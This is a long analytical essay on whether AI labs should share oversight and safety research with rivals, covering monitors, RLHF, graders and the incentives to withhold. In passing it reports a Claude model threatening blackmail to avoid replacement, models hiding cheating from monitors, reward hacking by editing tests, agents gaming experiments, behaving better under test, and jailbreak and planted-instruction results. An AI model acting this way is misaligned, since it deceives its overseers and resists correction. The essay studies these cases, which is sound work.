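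The difficulty extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models tested by the UK AI Security Institute are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the benchmark.

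A lab that shares an oversight method usually can't tell the recipient how much danger it removes. This makes risk compensation harder to manage, since the recipient can't work out how much extra deployment would cancel the benefit. The uncertainty is also a reason to share early, because a method may have been tried only on one lab's models, and a competitor with different models may find any flaws sooner.

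### What a paper leaves out

Even a good method may fail at a lab that lacks the operational know-how behind it. According to the same blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) protecting against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic knows as much about these classifiers as anyone, so a rival that had only read about them would probably take even longer to notice such a gap.

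Companies also remove information on purpose. Evaluators saw extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The assessment covered AI research in general, so papers on safety methods may not lose as much. Still, a detailed account of how a lab monitors its agents would reveal a good deal about what those agents do.

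Adopting these methods also takes resources. A monitor that adds a tenth to the cost of running each agent is easier to accept for a company with plenty of chips than for a Chinese company that is short of them because of American export controls. The company also needs people to read the monitor's alarms. Some monitors read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. A detector trained on Claude's internal activity would generally be useless on Alibaba's Qwen, because the two models represent things differently. Alibaba would need to know how the detector was trained and then train its own.

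Tests that look only at behaviour transfer between labs much more easily. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI converse with another in staged scenarios and looks for misaligned behaviour. It needs no access to the other model's internals. On release, Anthropic's researchers ran it on 14 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and China's Moonshot. This shows that rivals could run the tool, though a model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave better than usual.

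There is also some evidence on training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude look for ways to train bad habits out of small open-weight models made by other organisations, including Alibaba, Meta, Google and Microsoft. One habit was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Of the methods the agents tried against it on a Qwen model, 98% built on a technique that Google researchers had published in 2023. The best method worked, including on a test the agents had never seen. Longer runs on two bigger Chinese models, of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, reduced ten kinds of failure together.

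A published technique can therefore work on another lab's models, and one developed on American models can work on Chinese ones. But a single team did all the work with its own tools, so the study doesn't show whether a rival's staff could have done it from the papers alone. The team also made copying easier than it would be from most papers written by people. Each agent had to write up its method before training, and a second AI rejected any write-up that left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run.

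### Safety practice in American and Chinese labs

It is hard to say whether rivals would use the research they received, because most public comparisons of AI companies don't measure this. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. The largest gap was between third and fourth place, both held by American companies, which suggests that a company's nationality is a poor predictor of how seriously it takes safety.

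The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is likely to grade harshly. The index also rewards disclosure, which is a more serious problem for this comparison. Chinese companies are subject to state rules on AI and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies, so their grades may make their practice look worse than it is.

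In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI chose the tests, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants customers to buy American AI. The resulting bias could easily turn 20% into 30%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 8% and 94%. The figures are over a year old, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

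Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a monitoring platform in November 2025 that covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia scores each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards separately before combining the scores, which is sensible because a weak model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses most things. Concordia works with Chinese developers, which gives it better access to them but also a reason to avoid offending them.

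CAISI's findings are weak evidence of whether DeepSeek needs more papers, because methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests have been public for years. DeepSeek either did not prioritize them or lacked the staff and computing power to apply them well. Another paper would not fix that, but hands-on help might if the company wanted it.

None of these comparisons covers AI control inside the companies, where much of the danger would arise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer because it assessed the risk from AI agents that developers were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, but no Chinese company did. An American lab deciding whether to send a control method to Alibaba would therefore have very little evidence to inform its decision.

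It also might not have long to decide. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The comparison measures ability, not safety practice. But if limited ability is what mainly keeps the risk low, as METR thought in Anthropic's case, Chinese labs could lose that protection within months of American labs, and they would need time to install new safeguards.

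### What rivals have taken up

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of rivals copying one another. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of dangerous ability and included a promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. None was Chinese, although the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had written a framework with Concordia.

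Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his defence of it and a list of complaints from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility.

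The written framework therefore spread most easily. A company can write one in a few weeks without giving up much, but a promise to stop is hard to keep while competitors carry on, and Anthropic itself loosened its promise. Anthropic's example was also not the only reason frameworks spread, because California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large frontier developers to publish one.

AI control has also had a success. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research published experiments in which a trusted model checked the work of a stronger model acting as a saboteur. It is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Redwood paper probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because a company running thousands of agents would want to monitor them anyway, if only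 to prevent damage such as deleted files.

Debate between two AI systems has been adopted less. Researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, proposed it in 2018, and rivals have been free to use it for the eight years since. Secrecy therefore can't explain why *Comprehension Audits* could not find it, among other protocols, in production at any frontier lab. Debate takes extra computing power and a judge's time, and it promises the most on work that nobody can check, where a lab would struggle to tell whether it had helped. By contrast, when a monitor catches an agent deleting files, the lab can quickly see that the monitor was useful.

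If that is the pattern, rivals will readily adopt safeguards that also protect their own business, but publishing a method that mainly protects other people will often not be enough to get rivals to adopt it.

### If AI can do the research

Sharing may also soon be unnecessary if every lab can have AI invent the methods it needs. The best evidence so far is the study by Chen and colleagues. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and the leaking of private information. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared its score with the others.

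The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark, for instance, would be half of the possible improvement. The agents combined several benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on the answers of a stronger model, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

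For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

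Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not see how their idea scored and then improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Still, the study shows how cheap the attempts have become. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. A full run of five agents would cost at most $960, plus the chips.

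Small models are also easier to fix than the ones people worry about. In an early test at larger scale, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for around 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was told to work on, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks.

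The most important limit for this topic is that Chen and colleagues picked failures that a benchmark can score. They contrast these with scalable oversight, where people struggle to tell whether a method has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that on tasks like this, even honest AI agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a lab would then trust a system that it should not. In the August study, the team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, though more determined cheating might have escaped detection.

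When AI agents can find a fix for under a thousand dollars, sharing that fix saves a rival lab very little. But the agents still depended on shared knowledge. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research in the sycophancy runs, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the agents could no longer read one another's results, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. Rival labs that keep their results to themselves are in much the same position as agents that can't read one another's results.

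The agents also could not fix a failure unless someone gave them a benchmark for it, and optimising against only one benchmark gave results that did not generalise. As AI agents make research easier, a good set of tests therefore becomes more valuable to share, and a finished method less valuable. If OpenAI discovers that its agents collude, it could give Google several ways of testing for collusion, and Google's agents could look for a remedy that suits Google's models.

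This works less well for failures that appear only after an agent has been working for days, because each attempted fix needs a long and expensive trial. A method that another lab has already tested could still save months on those failures. Rivals also don't all have the same AI to do the research with. The code for the August study is public, but Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies based in China, so a Chinese lab would have to run it with a different model.

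## How oversight research can make AI more capable

Rivals are quickest to adopt safety methods that also improve their products, but a lab has the most reason to keep those methods to itself. For example, OpenAI's CriticGPT is a model that finds bugs in code. A lab can use its critiques to catch a faulty program before release, or to score programs when training a model to write better ones. The resulting model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but it also makes the lab more competitive and is probably better at hacking.

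### Why a better grader makes a better model

Labs train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a simple program. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

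Suppose a lab wants a model to plan chemistry experiments. The model writes sixteen plans for the same experiment, and a person scores them. If the person can't tell a good plan from a bad one, the scores are mostly noise. The lab then gives the person an AI assistant, which points out that the seventh plan uses a solvent that would destroy the product. With this help, the person's scores begin to reflect the quality of the plans. After many thousands of rounds of training on these scores, the model is better at planning chemistry experiments, even if the lab only wanted to check its work.

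A 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Two AI debaters argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones, the margin in favour of the correct answer was 76 percentage points with debate and 20 without. If the errors were random, training on the debate verdicts would push a model towards correct answers nearly four times as hard as training on the unaided ones, with the same questions and the same chips. The experiment tested only the judges, so nobody knows how much of that a trained model would have gained.

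Research that mainly detects failures does much less to make AI more capable. A test that measures how often a model lies doesn't show what a good chemistry plan looks like. A lab can still use almost any test as a grader, and training against a test for lying might make a model more honest and therefore more useful, or it might make the model better at lying. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating, and under heavy training it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Labs therefore have a safety reason not to use their detectors in training, which also limits how much this research improves capabilities.

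AI control adds little to what a model can do, but it makes a risky model easier to deploy. Suppose an engineer has to approve every action an agent takes and can review 200 a day. A monitor that approves 95% of the actions and sends the engineer the rest would let the same person supervise 4,000. The agent would get twenty times as much done without being any more capable. If the agent does AI research, the monitor also speeds up the development of more capable models.

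### The case of RLHF

RLHF began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for a good one. Instead, they asked people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems on goals that people find hard to specify. He planned to give the raters help from AI later, which would now count as scalable oversight.

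OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper showed that the method could improve a product. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained language models on these answers and rankings. The contractors preferred answers from one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

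RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use. The contractors judged how well the models followed instructions, and GPT-3 often carried on a text when the user wanted an answer, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. On some standard tests of reading and translation, the first versions trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3, and the team had to mix in ordinary pretraining to recover most of the loss. For the question of sharing, easier use still counts as a gain in capability, because companies compete for customers and investors, who pay for what they can use.

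ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. That month, Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended developing the method. He argued that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, that others would soon have developed RLHF, and that researchers needed to solve the simple problems before they could study the hard ones. He also thought that holding back useful methods would only let progress build up and then arrive more suddenly.

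Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had an effect on AI research comparable to $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that the convenient chat window and a stronger underlying model mattered more. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. He took Sydney as an example of how a company's chatbot behaves without RLHF, but he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

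Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as dangerous as the average dollar in AI, which would make the shift roughly three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race. Both estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work.

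Christiano was probably right that RLHF would have come anyway. Anthropic had its own version in 2022, and so did DeepMind, which used it for a chatbot called Sparrow. But another critic replied that if others would have done the work regardless, its safety benefit shrinks along with its harm. Christiano answered that doing the work sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is fair, but it's as true of the harm as of the benefit.

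### From human raters to reasoning models

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the next step was to have AI do some of the rating. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted to train harmless models with much less human labelling. The resulting models were also less evasive, which customers like, and any lab that replaces paid raters with a model saves money.

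OpenAI researchers then tried grading each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. For a 2023 paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in mathematics solutions. When a grader trained on these labels picked the best of a model's many attempts, the model solved 78% of a sample of competition problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained on final answers. The researchers argued that the method is safer because it rewards reasoning people can follow and approve. They welcomed its better performance because labs would then want to adopt it. For a lab worried about a rival, that performance gain is also a reason not to publish.

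The published evidence doesn't quite show that this research led directly to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1. Most of the reward for reasoning came from simple rule-based checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. DeepSeek had tried step-by-step graders and dropped them, partly because the model learned to exploit them. The reinforcement learning algorithm was a modified version of the one used for InstructGPT, so R1 draws on RLHF, but much less on later oversight research. OpenAI has published far less about how it trained its reasoning models.

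The reasoning models do show how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning when the grades are reliable. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and by their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A Chinese account of the same data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its reasoning model o1 scored 142.5, again at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than either but scored only 137.

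Progress across the industry fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and labs began to focus more on reinforcement learning. A later Epoch AI check, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found an acceleration on three of four measures.

Labs can check mathematics and code against answer keys or tests, but they have to rely on somebody's judgement to grade a research strategy or a legal argument. Scalable oversight is meant to help with tasks of this second kind, so its spillover into capabilities could be larger in future than it has been so far. The spillover would grow further if labs agreed to limit pretraining, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026. Kaplan objects that labs would then put more effort into reinforcement learning. If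 they did, a good grader would be one of a lab's most valuable assets.

### How researchers have measured spillover

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out which safety research is really capability research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmarks that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

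For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with general capability. The correlation was higher for two datasets used in scalable oversight research, at 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which asks about long texts. Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) had correlations between −28% and −43%. Resistance to sycophancy had −67%, so the more capable models in the sample tended to flatter their users more. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies could pass off ordinary progress as safety progress, and that much scalable oversight research amounts to repackaged work on capabilities.

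The numbers are sound, but they only weakly support that conclusion about oversight. A high score on GPQA shows that a model knows science, while an oversight experiment tests whether a weaker judge can get the truth from a stronger model. The debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, used QuALITY and measured how accurate the judges were. A fair test of an oversight method keeps the model the same and changes only the method.

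Ren and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such norms don't last. Once a benchmark becomes popular, people report any change that raises the score, including a switch to a bigger model. They cite research on whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted pictures, where early measures corrected for general ability and later ones didn't. This is a good reason to distrust a company's press release, but a lab can't use it to predict what will happen if it gives a particular method to a rival.

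A correlation across models also can't show how a method changes a model. Models that know more biology get worse safety scores on the study's test of dangerous knowledge, and those scores have a correlation of −87.5% with general capability, but deleting that knowledge from a model would not make it smarter. The correlation also depends heavily on the measure chosen. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with capability, and another had 20.1%, because the first also rewards being right. The study left out anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because they lacked established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about control.

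Later evidence is less systematic. Kaplan reported misalignment scores for four Claude models given the same training after pretraining. According to 机器之心, the scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. This looks like the pattern in *Safetywashing*, with safety rising alongside capability, but the improvement may not be real, since the largest model was the most likely to suspect a test. A lab deciding whether to share needs to know how safety research affects capability, and these scores concern only the effect of capability on safety.

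A lab could directly measure how much a safety method improves a model's capabilities by training the same model twice with the same computing power, once with the method and once without, and comparing the two on ordinary tasks. The InstructGPT and step-by-step papers report comparisons fairly close to this. Chen and colleagues already checked for damage to a model's general abilities. Publishing any gains on the same tests would take little extra work and would give labs better evidence than correlations.

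### Private capabilities, public alignment

If safety research could be separated from capability research, deciding whether to share it would be easy. An online essay, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, proposes that states publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests, while keeping capability research secret. It argues that alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model, so a country that publishes them keeps its lead while its adversaries become less likely to lose control of their systems. The essay compares this to giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

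But a lab can get ahead without a bigger model. The Sonnet models improved by ten points with almost no change in pretraining loss, and human raters preferred InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size. The essay concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capability, and places tests and monitoring tools at the safe end of a spectrum. For methods that improve both, it suggests removing the details that matter for capabilities, and accepting a small downside where that is impossible.

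Redaction works well for some research, such as tests for failures. It works badly for a grader, because the details that help a safety team also help someone trying to train a better programmer. To reproduce CriticGPT, for example, either would need to know what bugs the contractors inserted, how the lab ranked the critiques and how it kept false alarms down. Redactions can also be hard to describe. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

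The essay proposes leaving the decision to an independent body with technical expertise, similar to NIST, the American standards agency. Such a body could usefully settle the easy cases. For graders, it would have to decide whether sharing really adds little to AI capabilities, which depends on how much a single method is worth.

### How much a leaked method is worth

Kaplan's statement of December 2026 appears to favour secrecy. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If methods matter more than chips, a lab that leaks its methods loses most of its advantage.

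Fast progress also makes each method go out of date sooner. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a leaked method makes training m times as efficient, and algorithms improve by a factor of g a year, the leak saves a rival about log m / log g years. At Ho's rate, a method that halved the computing power needed would save between four and five months, and one that cut it by a fifth would save about six and a half weeks.

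Rivals may catch up faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At 60, the method that halves the computing power needed is worth only two months of progress. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the estimate depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The slower estimate is therefore a safer basis for deciding what to share.

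The value of a leak also depends on who receives it. A small company might get almost nothing from a method that saves Google months. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods give little or no benefit in small training runs but a large benefit in big ones. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, but its most important innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

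On the other hand, a rival with few chips saves more from being given a finished method, because it avoids all the failed experiments involved in discovering it. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, a lab with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power progresses about 35% as fast.

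Another worry concerns plans to publish algorithms and prevent their misuse by monitoring large computing clusters. These plans become much weaker if frontier models need relatively little computing power, as *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points out. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, and the strongest may well have needed more. That helps these plans for now, but the computing power needed to match any given model keeps falling.

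### What withholding costs

Keeping a method secret delays rivals less than its value suggests, because they also do research. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which had comparable results, and described how it was trained. Limited computing power is not always much of an obstacle either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and suggests that researchers could have developed about half of them under strict limits on computing power.

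As with RLHF, sharing a result does less good as well as less harm if the rival would have discovered it anyway. The effect of sharing therefore depends on which part of the research the rival would have found first. Every lab is looking hard for anything that improves its models, while fewer people are checking whether the graders can be fooled. A rival will probably work out on its own that AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but it may take much longer to notice that its grader rewards answers that only look right. A lab that has already noticed this problem could disclose it without sharing its whole training method.

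Rivals will also train on difficult tasks with whatever graders they have, and a bad grader can produce a model that is both capable and deceptive. Kaplan says Anthropic runs thousands of training environments and warns that intense training can amplify a flaw in any one of them into misbehaviour. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. A rival without access to better oversight could therefore end up with a model that is only slightly less capable but a good deal more dangerous.

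This makes a reasonable case for sharing graders with a lab that is already training on such tasks, especially a commercial rival at about the same level. The case is weaker for a lab that has no way to train on them, because the grader may be what it needs to start. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, and they separate direct gains in ability from the help a method gives a lab in deploying a model it would otherwise restrict.

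| Kind of work | Direct gain in ability | Help in deploying risky models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders for work people cannot judge, such as critics and debate | High | Medium | They supply a training signal where a lab had none |
| Step-by-step grading of reasoning | Medium | Low | It improved results in mathematics, but DeepSeek managed without it |
| Training away known bad habits, such as sycophancy | Low to medium | Medium | Users get a better product, but the model learns few new skills |
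| Detectors that read a model's internal activity | Low, but uncertain | Medium | They look for trouble, though understanding a model could suggest better designs |
| Tests for failures, such as Petri | Low | Low | They reveal a problem without showing what good work looks like |
| Monitors for AI agents | Low | High | One person can supervise many more agents, including agents that do AI research |
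| Access limits and shutdown procedures | Very low | Medium | They teach the model nothing, but make a lab more willing to run it |
| Reports that a failure exists | Very low | Very low | The recipient learns what to look for and little else |

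## Why companies publish or withhold safety research

A good grader makes a lab's models more reliable, and customers pay for reliability, so a lab that shares its grader gives up something it could have sold. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post about this kind of safety hoarding, draws on accounts from current and former staff of three labs. Its writer was confident that frontier labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thought that ordinary obstacles such as lack of time probably explain most of the withholding.

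### What a lab gains by keeping research private

Reward hacking illustrates the commercial motive. A model that reward hacks scores well without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests its code has to pass. Programmers who pay for a coding model dislike this, so a lab that can reliably prevent it has a better product until its competitors can too.

Regulation could make a lead in safety even more valuable. If the law required evidence that a model was safe before its release, the lab with the best safety methods could start selling while its rivals were still gathering that evidence. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 includes risk assessments, testing and audits. A law like that would probably give labs more reason to withhold safety research unless it also required them to share it. But if labs had to publish their safety research, they might relabel it as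 capability research or do less of it.

Candid findings also bring bad press. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a staged test a Claude model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Many news articles vilified Claude, and one commenter on LessWrong thought the press was punishing Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research. A month later Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found that the behaviour was common, but the articles about Claude had already appeared. A lab may even want to hide a safeguard that works but is too expensive to run in its products, because people would ask why the lab isn't using it.

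Companies also weigh legal risk. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. If a company had published a paper describing such a failure before a death, the paper could help the family argue that the company knew. Withholding research is also legally risky, because courts can order a company to hand it over. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags, for about ten years before it recalled 2.5 million vehicles. It paid $625 million in compensation, for claims that included 124 deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

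Labs also have some good reasons to withhold research. A paper on how to bypass a released model's safeguards helps criminals, and a grader can help a rival build a more capable model. Some researchers also worry that models learn to misbehave from training on text about misbehaving AI, though labs could probably deal with that by filtering their training data. A lab that cites one of these reasons may still be hoarding, for instance if it withholds a dual-use method but uses it to improve its own products.

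### Whether customers pay for safety against catastrophe

Another commenter on the LessWrong post said that as a customer they "would not care at all" how likely their supplier was to cause a catastrophe, because it would hurt everyone, whichever lab they bought from. By contrast, a customer whose AI agent deletes a database has to pay for the damage.

A hypothetical example shows how weak a customer's incentive to choose a safer lab is. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, provides one ten-thousandth of a lab's revenue, and would lose everything in a catastrophe. Suppose also that moving all of the lab's revenue to a safer competitor would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is a generous assumption. The company's own switch would then cut that chance by about one in a million. This reduction is worth $1,000 a year to the company, far less than it would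 pay for a model that made slightly fewer mistakes.

The post's writer replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. An agent that diverts computing power to its own tasks may be a sign of something much worse, but it also costs the customer money, so a lab can sell the fix. Labs can also sell much of their AI control work, because businesses want monitors on their agents anyway. It is harder to sell a method for detecting a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because the model serves customers well until then.

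The commenter added that a customer who cared about the risk to humanity would want the lab to publish, because other labs could then use its methods to become safer too. So neither selfish nor altruistic customers give a lab much reason to withhold research that helps only against catastrophe. A lab might still withhold such research because it is embarrassing or slow to write up, or because regulation has made it valuable.

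The bigger problem may be that labs have too little commercial reason to do this research at all. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and considered what the companies stood to gain from each kind of work. They found three areas with few or no papers where incentives seemed unlikely to strengthen. One was "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. That forecast looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, which now lists model organisms among the topics of its fellowship programme. Commercial incentives are not the only influence on what labs research, since some of the people running them also worry about catastrophe.

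### What a lab gains by publishing

Researchers build their careers on published work, so a lab that lets them publish can hire better ones. Publication also brings free criticism. A university group might test a lab's detector on other models and find that it fails. Each lab also has some interest in preventing accidents at the others. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and within days Toyota paused its own tests on American public roads. A serious accident at one AI lab could bring restrictions on all of them.

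Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to strengthen these incentives. In his November essay, he writes that one company can improve the others by publishing safety methods they can adopt and detailed analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. It can also adopt responsible practices that attract the best recruits, which pressures competitors to match them. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

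Recruits can only reward what they can see, though. A candidate can check whether a lab publishes its safety research or hosts embedded evaluators, but can't tell whether its monitors work. Competition for recruits therefore probably spreads visible practices faster than effective ones. It also gives labs some reason to share, since a lab keeps the credit for a method it published even after others have copied it.

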